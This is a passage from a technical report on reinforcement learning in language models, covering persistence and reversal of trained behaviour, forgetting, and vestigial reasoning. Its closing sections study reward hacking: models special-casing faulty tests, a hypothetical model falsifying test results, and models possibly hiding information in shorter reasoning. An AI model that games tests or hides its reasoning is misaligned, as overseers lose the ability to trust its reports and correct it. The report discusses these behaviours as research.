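He finds selective pauses more promising. In his account of human compassion, people learn how to respond to others mainly when those others are present, and the learning pauses when they are absent. Otherwise, people might gradually learn to betray absent friends, because doing so often brings no immediate penalty. On this account, the brain pauses learning when its evidence about other people is poor, whereas the action-conditioned rule stops learning when the critic's prediction is good and could therefore preserve a well-predicted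 mistake.

Byrnes offers no solution, and he separates his argument from research on KL penalties in language models. Those penalties keep a model's behaviour close to its earlier behaviour, while his argument is about what an AI wants. He considers that distinction clear in a brain-like AI but disputed in systems that train a policy directly, such as those using PPO.

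## What happens to a behaviour when its expected reward is removed or reversed

PPO keeps strengthening a rewarded answer after the critic has learned to predict the reward, whereas the action-conditioned rule stops. The difference matters if a developer later stops rewarding the answer or starts rewarding another one.

The two-answer example can show how the policy would respond. As before, A earns 1, B earns 0, and the policy has one adjustable weight, the log-odds of A. The calculations are this report's own and use exact gradients, so they follow the average update and ignore sampling noise. One time unit is one step at a learning rate of 1, or 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

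### A reward balanced by a KL penalty

Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time and the penalty coefficient β is 0.5. Training raises the probability of A until the penalty offsets the reward, which happens at p = 0.88:

total for A = 1 − 0.5 × log(0.88 ÷ 0.5) = 1 − 0.283 = 0.717

total for B = 0 − 0.5 × log(0.12 ÷ 0.5) = 0 + 0.717 = 0.717

B gets a credit because the policy now produces it less often than the reference model does. An exact critic predicts 0.717 before the policy chooses an answer. The prediction error is therefore zero after either answer, even though A still scores higher than B.

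At this point the reward still pushes the log-odds of A up by 0.105 per time unit, and the penalty pushes them down by the same amount. If the developer removes the reward, the total for A drops to −0.283, one point below the critic's estimate, and the log-odds begin to fall at 0.105 per time unit. A fully predicted reward can therefore be necessary to keep a behaviour at its present strength, even when it produces no new learning.

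This balance holds for any number of answers. It follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also derives. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that, with an entropy bonus, the reward minus the log-probability term equals the value for every action at the best policy. This is the matching result for the critic, since an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference.

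With a weaker penalty, training may end long before the policy reaches this balance. If β is 0.1, the balance is at p = 0.99995, and the policy would need about 22,000 time units to get there from p = 0.5, even if the penalty didn't slow it down.

### A reward that stops

Suppose there is no KL penalty, training has raised p to 0.99, and both answers earn 0 from now on. Neither answer is better than the other, so the average update is zero and the policy keeps giving A.

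The policy is briefly disturbed while the critic still predicts a reward of 0.99. The reward for each A falls short of the prediction, which lowers the log-odds of A by 0.0099. The reward for each B falls short by the same amount, which makes B less likely and raises the log-odds of A by 0.98. With 99 As for every B, the two effects cancel on average. If the critic closes a tenth of the gap at each step and the policy happens to give only A, p ends at 0.989. If the first response is B, that step raises p to 0.996. Because the shortfall is the same for both answers, it does not favour switching to B on average, although Chung and colleagues describe a policy with too high a baseline as second-guessing itself.

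The result would be different if the same negative prediction error lowered only the chosen answer's score. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) propose such an update, which adds the prediction error to the chosen action's score and leaves the other scores unchanged. With an exact critic, its average equals the ordinary policy gradient, but when the critic overestimates the reward, the update moves the policy towards equal probabilities for all actions. In the example above, choosing A six times in a row would lower p from 0.99 to about 0.49. The method was designed for policies that have settled on one action before the environment changes. Ordinary updates to such policies are almost zero, even when the rewards are noisy.

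In extinction experiments with animals, the expectation of reward and the behaviour decline together. In PPO without a penalty, only the critic's reward estimate declines, because the policy doesn't use that estimate when it chooses an answer. One possible reason for the difference is that pressing a lever takes effort, so an animal does better to stop once the food is gone. If giving A reduced the reward by 0.01, the policy would also stop giving A eventually, but p would take about 10,800 time units to fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

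A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it, so if the reward is removed, the best policy is the reference model again. The return is much slower when β is small. With β at 0.5, p falls from 0.88 to 0.55 in about 23 time units, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 takes about 26,000 when β is 0.001.

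Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, help to explain why the return can be so slow. They prove that with an entropy bonus, the distance to the best policy shrinks exponentially, but the guaranteed fraction removed at each step is the product of the learning rate, the size of the bonus and the probability of the rarest action. That fraction is tiny when the bonus is small or the alternative is rare.

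### A reward that moves to the other answer

If B now earns 1 and A earns 0, the average update to the log-odds of A is −p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, this is only −0.0099, although the policy is wrong 99 times out of 100. The update was equally small when the policy was approaching 0.99 from below. The time it takes to move between 0.5 and p is the same in both directions:

time = odds − 1 ÷ odds + 2 × log(odds), where odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

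Reaching 0.99 from 0.5 takes about 108 time units, and reaching 0.999 takes about 1,013. Reversing the reward makes the policy retrace the same path. The table also gives the times for GRPO with very large groups, which divides by the standard deviation, and for supervised training on answer B:

| Probability of A when the reward reverses | Time to return to 0.5, exact gradient | With GRPO's division | With supervised training on B | Chance that eight samples include B |
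|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 108 | 20 | 6 | 7.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,013 | 63 | 8 | 0.8% |

Training p from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the average reward by only 0.009, which someone watching the reward would barely notice, but it adds about 905 time units to a later reversal. Most of the delay also comes before the behaviour visibly weakens. A reversal that starts at p = 0.99 takes 108 time units, and 95 of them pass before p falls to 0.9.

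Mei and colleagues prove that the method generally approaches certainty this slowly. When each action has its own weight, the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and no learning rate up to 1 makes it shrink faster. Their guarantee also gets weaker as the lowest probability that the best action reaches during training gets smaller, in proportion to the square of that probability. In the two-answer example, giving each answer its own weight makes the log-odds move twice as fast, which halves the times in the exact-gradient column but doesn't change how they grow.

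The critic's old prediction affects which responses contribute to the reversal, but not its average speed. If the critic still predicts 0.99, an A earns 0.99 less than predicted and a B earns 0.01 more, and either one lowers the log-odds of A by 0.0099. Once the critic has learned the new average of 0.01, an A lowers them by 0.0001 and a B by 0.98, so almost all of the change in the policy comes from rare Bs. A critic that is slow to update can therefore make the early part of a reversal steadier.

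In *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), Hennes, Morrill and colleagues tested how a policy-gradient learner handles a reversal in a coin-matching game. The learner earned 1 for matching its opponent's coin and −1 otherwise. The opponent showed heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner saw what every choice would have earned, so sampling noise did not affect the results. Even with a tuned learning rate, its total reward fell short of the best fixed choice's by an amount that grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When the game included a third choice that always lost, the shortfall grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

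They compared the policy gradient with Hedge, an algorithm that adds up each choice's rewards and turns the totals into probabilities. Hedge's shortfall stayed constant. The policy gradient multiplies every change in a choice's score by that choice's current probability, so tails rose slowly after the switch because the policy had almost stopped choosing it. Hedge doesn't use this factor. In the two-answer example, it would reach a probability of 0.99 in 4.6 time units and undo that training in another 4.6. But Hedge's scores keep growing with every rewarded round, so after 1,013 time units of training, it too would need 1,013 to return to 0.5. Leaving out the probability factor speeds up learning, but training past saturation still makes the behaviour take longer to reverse.

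### Removal and reversal under the action-conditioned rule

The action-conditioned rule limits this problem because each answer's score stops changing once the critic predicts its reward. In the simplified version that adds the whole error to the chosen answer's score, removing the reward also exactly reverses the training. Suppose the score for A starts at 0 and the critic closes a tenth of the gap between its prediction and the reward on each try. By the time it predicts the reward of 1, the errors have added 10 to the score, and p is 0.99995. If A then earns 0, the errors of −1, −0.9, −0.81 and so on add up to −10, so the score returns to 0 and p to 0.5.

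After eight unrewarded As, p is already below 0.99. This is true whether the developer stopped training as soon as the critic's prediction was accurate or continued for another million steps. If B earns 1 after the change, the score for A falls in the same way, even before the policy samples B, and B gains 10 once the policy tries it often enough.

This is the closest parallel to extinction under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In both cases, none of the original learning survives, whereas in real animals some of it does.

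The probability of A returns exactly to its starting value only under the simplified update. If the rule multiplies the error by the policy-gradient direction, with learning rates of 1 for both networks, one rewarded A raises p from 0.5 to 0.62. One unrewarded A then lowers it only to 0.53, because an error of the same size has less effect at the higher probability. The return also depends on keeping the critic. If the developer starts the next stage of training with a new critic that predicts 0 for A, an unrewarded A produces no error, and the behaviour stays. The prisoner's dilemma experiment with this rule used the same rewards throughout, so it didn't test removing or reversing a reward.

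### How sampling changes the picture

In a real training run, B can be rewarded only when the policy produces it. With eight responses per prompt, about one group in 13 contains a B when p is 0.99, and about one in 125 when p is 0.999. After a reversal, every response in an all-A group earns 0, so GRPO makes no update from that group. According to *SPS* (2026), DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong. It would therefore usually drop a saturated prompt whose correct answer has changed, even though the policy now needs correcting on that prompt.

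When B does appear, it has a large effect. In a group of eight with one rewarded B, GRPO lowers the log-odds of A by about 0.33, compared with 0.11 if it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Reversal in a single run would therefore happen in occasional jumps, separated by long periods with no change.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used supervised training to push the probability of a particular film quotation almost to zero, then rewarded models for producing it exactly. The models never produced it and never learned it. Without this suppression, Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation about 3.5 per cent of the time and learned it after a plateau of 40 steps, while Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 per cent and failed to learn it. The two models also differ in size and training, so the results don't locate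 an exact threshold. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text that resembled the quotation, reinforcement learning could teach even behaviours that started with a negligible probability, because the policy no longer had to produce the whole quotation by chance.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports similar results for small language models trained on a puzzle game in which the player has to decide when a familiar action has failed often enough to try another. Reinforcement learning made the models switch more often where switching was rewarded and less often where it wasn't, but only if they already sometimes tried the right action. Training on rewards for familiar actions therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to keep repeating them after they fail.

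### How clipping changes the picture

PPO's clipping limits the relative change in an answer's probability, which holds back an unlikely answer such as B much more than a likely one, as *DAPO* (2025) also points out. If B's probability could grow by only 28 per cent in each round, the limit used in an example in *UP* (2026), it would need 16 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and 26 rounds from 0.001. Clipping therefore makes reversal slower than the original training. But starting from 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds only 10 rounds, whereas it raises the time calculated above from 108 to 1,013 units, so the scarcity of Bs is usually the greater obstacle.

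The limit applies only to B's own contribution. If the critic still expects the old reward, each A has a negative advantage, which can continue to lower A's probability, and so raise B's, after B's own contribution has stopped.

Clipping can also affect the policy when a reward stops. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of PPO's two clipping limits. The lower limit stops PPO from reducing a token's probability too far, and under typical conditions it makes the policy more varied, while the upper limit makes it less varied. The proof depends on language models giving most of the probability to a few tokens. While a critic still expects a reward that has stopped, every advantage is negative, so only the lower limit can apply. By the paper's formula, the policy should then become slightly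 more varied rather than stay the same. In the two-answer example, clipping limits how far a rare B can lower its own probability, but the many As continue to raise B's probability.

If the developer replaces the reward with random noise instead of a constant 0, the advantages never settle at zero. Chen and colleagues calculate that without clipping, coin-flip rewards make a two-answer policy less varied on average if the probability of one answer is between 0.176 and 0.824, and more varied otherwise. A saturated behaviour would therefore weaken slightly, although at small learning rates a real difference in reward has a much larger effect. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its responses became more varied without clipping and less varied with it, although clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens.

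### More than one alternative

With only two answers, weakening A strengthens B. A language model can replace A with many other responses, and most of them may be wrong. Suppose each answer has its own weight, A has a probability of 0.99, and 100 others share the remaining 0.01 equally. If all 100 now earn the reward, A falls to 0.5 in about 107 time units. If only one of them earns it, that answer starts at 0.0001 and needs about 5,000 time units to become as common as A, compared with 54 if B were the only alternative. Training a policy to stop doing something can therefore be much faster than training it to do one specific thing instead.

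The policy may also settle temporarily on a different answer. This caused the delay of more than 7,000 steps in the earlier three-action example, which Mei and colleagues also use. The best action started with a probability of 1 per cent and the second-best with 5 per cent, so the policy first moved towards the second-best. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 steps.

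Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this problem can become far worse. In their example, the starting model gives an optimal response to a prompt at least one time in six. Training steadily raises the average reward but makes the optimal response exponentially rare before the policy begins to recover. This happens even with exact gradients and a separate weight for each response. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy has little effect until the optimal response is already extremely rare.

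Huang and colleagues suggest resetting the reference model to the latest policy at intervals. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, because the policy needs to improve only a little before the next reset. But when a reward stops, the policy would return to the latest reference, which might already have learned the behaviour, rather than to the model from before training.

An entropy bonus is meant to keep alternatives available, but according to *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), it brings little benefit in language models because they have so many possible responses and so few good ones. Suppose token A has a reward of 1, 50,000 other tokens have a reward of 0, and the bonus has a coefficient of 0.1. The best policy then produces A only 31 per cent of the time, because each of the other tokens keeps a small probability. The paper proposes calculating the bonus over a smaller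 set of tokens. A KL penalty avoids much of this problem because the reference model already gives meaningless tokens very little probability.

### How shared weights change the picture

The calculations so far treat one prompt in isolation. If a behaviour appears in many prompts and the reward changes in all of them, shared weights partly compensate for unlucky sampling. When p is 0.99, a batch of 100 such prompts with eight responses each contains eight Bs on average. Each B can also weaken A on the other prompts, so the policy follows the exact-gradient calculation more closely than it would with one prompt. But p still takes about 108 time units to return to 0.5, because the average update is no larger.

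Updates shared across prompts can also work against a reversal. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes models' losing the ability to solve some problems during reinforcement learning to interference, in which training on some problems harms performance on others. Problems that the model solves early get most of the reinforcement. If A is still correct on those problems, training on them may also strengthen A on prompts where it has become wrong.

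Training can also make a model more certain about text outside the training domain. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell during training on both prompts and responses. Prompt entropy fell faster in the training domain than in other domains. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *DCPO* (2025) found that about 95 per cent of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after 60 steps, and about 97 per cent after 100. Many of these tokens may be routine parts of words or formulas, so the figures could overstate the share of the model's decisions that are hard to reverse.

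Guarantees are harder to prove when weights are shared. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the result of exponential convergence with an entropy bonus to policies that calculate their scores from a fixed set of shared features, assuming those features can represent the values well enough. The proof doesn't cover language models, which also learn their features during training.

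Changes in the features may be part of the reason that a lost behaviour is slower to relearn after long training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tested this with networks that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that lacked some of its rules. The longer this second stage lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules. After a short second stage, they relearned most levels of the grammar much faster than a new network could learn them, much as animals quickly relearn an extinguished response. After a long second stage, they no longer had this advantage. The experiment used supervised training, so the probability factor in the policy gradient can't have caused the delay.

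*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes a similar problem when reinforcement learning follows too much supervised fine-tuning. The models became overconfident in their choice of tokens and improved little under the new rewards. The proposed remedy, which partly merges the model's weights with those of the original model and resets selected neurons, improved later reinforcement learning on mathematics and on tasks that require a series of actions. This supports the prediction that overconfidence makes later changes harder, but the loss also became more sensitive to small changes in the weights, an effect the two-answer example does not include.

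## Evidence on which trained behaviours persist in language models

The calculations on removal and reversal covered a single behaviour whose own reward changed. Most experiments on language models instead train a model on a new task and measure how much of its earlier ability it loses, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The new training usually neither rewards nor punishes the old behaviour, so any loss comes from changes to weights that both tasks use.

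These experiments provide little direct evidence about critics, because nearly all of them use GRPO or another method without one. Brief searches found no study that compares PPO with critic-free training on forgetting, retention or ease of reversal, and none that changes only the critic's accuracy and measures any of these outcomes. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in 1,200 training runs, but they examined performance and compute use.

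### Learning from rewards and learning from examples

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on MATH and on two sets of safety prompts.

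Some models learned with GRPO, earning 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Others learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct responses from a larger model. A third group used REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which here multiplied each update by the reward without subtracting a baseline. In each cell below, the first number is the change on the trained task and the second is the average change on the other tasks, both in percentage points:

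| Model and trained task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
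| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

The supervised models may have changed more because of their training settings. When Chen and colleagues lowered the supervised learning rate, the models forgot less but no longer reached the same score on the trained task, even with more training.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the best trade-offs that GRPO and supervised training could reach between learning a new task and keeping existing abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on those benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised training, most sharply after training on mathematics.

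Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain this result. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the penalty and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting in every case except the Llama models trained on instructions. The penalty may have helped those models, but GRPO usually preserved earlier abilities without it.

### Why the source of the training data matters

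Both groups think the main reason is that reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own current responses, whereas supervised training can move it towards text very unlike its own.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and C, and one wrong answer, B. The policy gives A with probability 0.6, C with 0.3 and B with 0.1. If training only removes B and keeps the ratio of A to C, A rises to 0.67 and C to 0.33, and the KL divergence from the old policy is 0.105. If a developer instead supplies examples containing only C and the policy learns them perfectly, the divergence is 1.20, although the policy is no more accurate (calculated for this report).

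Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing the wrong answers in this way gives the smallest possible divergence for a perfect score. They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the correct policy closest to the starting one. Their proof treats training as alternately filtering responses and refitting the policy. An ordinary gradient with a separate weight for each answer gives a slightly different result because it also favours whichever correct answer is more common. When B has fallen to 0.01, A is at about 0.79, not 0.66 (calculated for this report). The policy still stays much closer to its starting point than one trained only on C.

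Shenfeld and colleagues separated the choice of data from the use of rewards in a small experiment. They taught a network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so many different policies could score perfectly. Divergence from the original network on the digits accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy on clothing. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize this divergence preserved more of that accuracy than reinforcement learning did, so rewards were not necessary for retention.

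Divergence is a weaker guide in language models. It accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the *RL's Razor* experiments, but Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, or about 27 per cent of the variation. Qwen 1.5B lost 14 points on other tasks after supervised training on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, with a divergence of 3.0. It lost only 0.9 points after GRPO training on Countdown, with a divergence of 34.9. Divergences on such different tasks may not be comparable, but the example shows that a small change on the new task doesn't guarantee a small change elsewhere.

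To limit forgetting, training data generated by the model itself also has to be recent. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on correct responses from the starting model caused considerable forgetting, but it caused little or none when they generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data. Supervised training on responses saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

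### The closest evidence on prediction

Of these results, those for REINFORCE come closest to testing whether prediction affects retention. REINFORCE gives a correct response the full reward no matter how predictable that reward has become, while GRPO makes no update once every response is correct.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage estimate affects how much a model learns but has little effect on how much it forgets. Neither method caused a meaningful loss of knowledge, which supports their conclusion. On Countdown, the Llama model trained with REINFORCE also lost nothing, but it had learned far less than the GRPO model, so it had less opportunity to forget.

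The instruction results fit their conclusion less well. The Llama model gained about the same from both methods but lost 7.7 points elsewhere with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. Qwen gained a third as much with REINFORCE as with GRPO and still lost more. These differences could be due to chance. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtracting a prediction. In the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the two methods had similar trade-offs.

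*Taming the Implicit* (2026) reports a clearer difference between baselines. Multimodal models, which process images as well as text, were trained on a sequence of tasks. Models trained with GRPO retained earlier tasks well, as did those trained with RLOO, whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Models trained with ReMax did worse. ReMax's baseline is the reward of a single response, generated by always choosing the most likely token, so it is usually a less precise estimate of the average reward. The three methods also differ in how they sample and scale their updates. Even the models trained with GRPO and RLOO forgot much more in the later stages, especially after training on mathematics and logic.

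Inaccurate reward predictions could plausibly cause forgetting by adding noise to the updates. If every response to a prompt earns 1, this noise averages to zero, but it still moves weights that other tasks use. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified model of training in which a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to the average squared advantage. For a prompt where every response earns 1, this report calculates that average as 1 with no baseline, 0.01 with a critic that predicts 0.9, and 0 with an exact critic. An accurate critic might therefore protect other abilities by leaving the weights unchanged once the policy has mastered a prompt.

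Researchers could test this idea by running PPO twice from the same model on the same prompts, adding noise to the critic in one run, and comparing the two models on earlier tasks. Pan and colleagues added noise to a critic in this way in FrozenLake, but measured the effect only on the game the policy was learning.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated forgetting because they tested abilities that were too easy to keep. Some used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so the model may have seen them in pretraining. The group assembled five recent sets of visual problems, covering medical books, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, and trained models on them one after another. Standard reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent this and made new tasks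 harder to learn.

The explanation lies in where GRPO calculates the penalty. While a model learns navigation, the penalty discourages changes to its answers on navigation prompts. Its answers to medical questions can change without any charge, because no medical questions are in the batch. Luo and colleagues prove a limit that applies when one measures divergence on the old task instead:

loss of average reward ≤ range of rewards × √(response length × average divergence per token ÷ 2)

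For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 per token allows a loss of up to 0.22 (this report's calculation). The actual loss may be much smaller, but the formula shows why tiny changes can matter in long responses. It also helps reconcile this study with *RL's Razor*. Divergence on the new task can predict forgetting when old and new prompts are similar, but it is a weaker predictor when they are far apart. Similarly, in a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the new target was far from anything the policy already did.

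Luo and colleagues reduced forgetting at three model sizes by penalizing changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. The method needs no data from those tasks, and its success suggests that interference between tasks caused the forgetting, not the mere absence of reward for the earlier ones.

Two studies found different amounts of forgetting after GRPO training on legal data. *CapTrack* (2026) reports preliminary runs in which other abilities fell by about 4 per cent on average, similar to the loss from direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. In a Llama model, the ability to follow instructions and keep to a required format fell further. *Typhoon-S* (2026) found no severe forgetting after training on NitiBench, a set of Thai legal questions. The model improved at chat and kept its scores on mathematics and general knowledge.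 The studies used different models, rewards and tests, so they don't show which of these explains the different results.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether safety behaviour survives later training. Fine-tuning Mistral models with GRPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset for general helpfulness, made their responses much longer, and so their answers to harmful requests became more detailed. Including a small portion of the original safety data in the later stage helped prevent this loss of safety. In a separate supervised experiment, raising the learning rate tenfold made safety deteriorate faster and also damaged general response quality.

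Adding safety data helped, which suggests that the behaviour declined partly because the later stage did not specifically reward it. Ordinary helpfulness training corrects a model that has begun to answer harmful requests only if its prompts include such requests and the reward penalizes the answers. Even if the model predicted the safety reward perfectly at the end of the first stage, that prediction can't maintain the behaviour once the safety prompts are gone.

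*C-GRPO* (2026), which describes a method for using less computation on easy prompts, offers a more optimistic argument. It argues that training on saturated prompts can't push the policy away from the right answers, because GRPO makes no update from them. However, updates from other prompts still could. The paper also claims that the KL penalty limits drift, which is doubtful given the evidence from Luo and colleagues. Its most convincing point is that a prompt will receive more computation again if the model starts to fail on it, but this protects only prompts that stay in the training data.

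For the same reason, a harmful behaviour can appear persistent when later training never gave the model a chance to show it. Suppose a model learns to falsify test results in long programming tasks, and a developer then rewards honesty in short conversations. The model can't falsify a test in these conversations, so it never earns a lower reward for doing so. If it still falsifies tests afterwards, this doesn't show that the behaviour resists correction. To show that, the developer would first have to include programming tasks in the training and check that the model sometimes tries an honest solution. If it almost never does, the shortage of honest samples could explain why correction is slow, as in the reversal calculations for a saturated behaviour.

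### Reasoning that outlives its purpose

A trained behaviour may also persist because removing it brings no reward. Caleb Biddulph (2025) applies this idea in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, arguing that some of the reasoning that models write before their answers is left over from earlier in training, like a vestigial organ.

Biddulph's main evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a study by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to judge loan applications by a simple hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned the rule but rarely mentioned nationality in its reasoning. At Biddulph's suggestion, Arditi then made the trained model answer without reasoning. The model had followed the rule 99.5 per cent of the time when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it did so 73.6 per cent of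 the time with the original instructions and 81.3 per cent with instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

Biddulph attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format. That is possible, since changing the instructions alone recovered nearly eight points. But if guessing would score 50 per cent, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing (this report's calculation), so some of the written reasoning may still have been useful.

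A short calculation shows when training reinforces a habit like this. Let q be the share of responses in which the policy writes a certain phrase. If one weight controls the phrase, its log-odds change on average by:

q × (1 − q) × (success rate with the phrase − success rate without it)

Suppose q is 0.5, and the policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the phrase and 50 per cent without it. The average update is then +0.1. If the policy later learns to succeed 99 per cent of the time either way, the average update is zero, and nothing removes the phrase. Its frequency can then drift because of sampling noise or updates from other prompts. A KL penalty pulls the frequency back towards its original value, and a penalty of 0.01 for the extra length gives an average update of −0.0025. One commenter on Biddulph's post expects a length penalty to eliminate most useless reasoning. Biddulph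 agrees that it might, but worries that it would also encourage models to hide information in fewer words.

A phrase that doesn't affect what follows gets no reinforcement of its own on average, even if it usually appears in successful responses. This is because the policy draws each token at random, given the text so far, so the difference in success between two possible tokens is caused by that choice. Biddulph's claim that training reinforces reasoning because it correlates with reward, whether or not it causes the reward, therefore needs qualification.

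Biddulph's example of a counterintuitive loan rule fits this account. The rule is to approve applicants whose net income is negative. Early in training, a model that mentions income tends to favour applicants with high incomes and get the answer wrong, so avoiding the subject improves its answers. Later, the model can apply the rule without writing it down, and mentioning income no longer affects its answers, but it still avoids the subject.

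Habits that don't affect reward can still spread by chance, and a learned critic might help limit this. Suppose half the responses to a prompt succeed. One response has reached the right answer and has a 99 per cent chance of earning the reward, and the policy then adds a stock phrase that doesn't change that chance. If the response succeeds, GRPO gives the phrase an advantage of about +1. With an exact critic, its advantage is +0.01 when λ is 1 and 0 when λ is 0 (calculated for this report). GRPO's random updates to the phrase's probability are therefore much larger. PPO with an accurate critic might accumulate fewer such habits, although real critics often fail to detect when a response has reached the right answer.

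Other explanations of strange reasoning remain possible. According to *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, the nonsense tokens in one training run seemed to serve no function. A commenter expected the model to learn to use them with longer training because they were already there. A leftover habit can thus acquire a purpose later, and a test at one moment in training can't rule this out.

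### Good answers with suspicious reasoning

The post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) shows that reasoning can pass on a tendency that the final answers don't contain. The experiment used programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a model could pass it only by special-casing it, which the researchers counted as a hack. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it hacked 28 per cent of the time. They then sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest solutions and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples.

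After fine-tuning on these examples without the instruction to hack, GPT-4o-mini hacked more often on new problems than it had before training. After fine-tuning on the same examples with the instruction kept in the prompts, it hacked less often. The reasoning in half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass them, and 20 per cent included a remark that one test was incorrect.

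This was supervised training, with no critic and no reward during the updates, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have the same effect. The change of prompt can explain the result. Suppose a model talks about passing tests in 10 per cent of its responses to an ordinary prompt and in 50 per cent when told to hack. Training it to give the second set of responses to the ordinary prompt raises the rate from 10 towards 50 per cent, even if such talk has no effect on the quality of the code. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would generate its responses from the same prompt it trains on, so this cause of the increase would be absent.

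Filtering might have contributed too. One commenter suggested that the honest examples came disproportionately from problems that were hard to hack, so the model learned to talk about hacking wherever it could. Choosing the best of ten responses reduces this imbalance, because many easily hacked problems still yield an honest solution. Another commenter suspected that the automatic judge had missed some hacks. Ariana Azarbal, who ran the experiment, had found and removed two or three such cases by hand, and she saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

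The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. The honest answers presumably influenced those two models more than the suspicious reasoning did. Even so, every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter noted that training on written reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely, but need not strengthen the computation that originally produced it, because the gradient follows the easiest way to make the same tokens more likely. The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning more directly than the claim about the original computation. Several readers suggested repeating it with the reasoning removed from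 the examples, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test. If the hacking disappeared, the written reasoning would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the honest code itself must have carried some trace of the instruction to hack.
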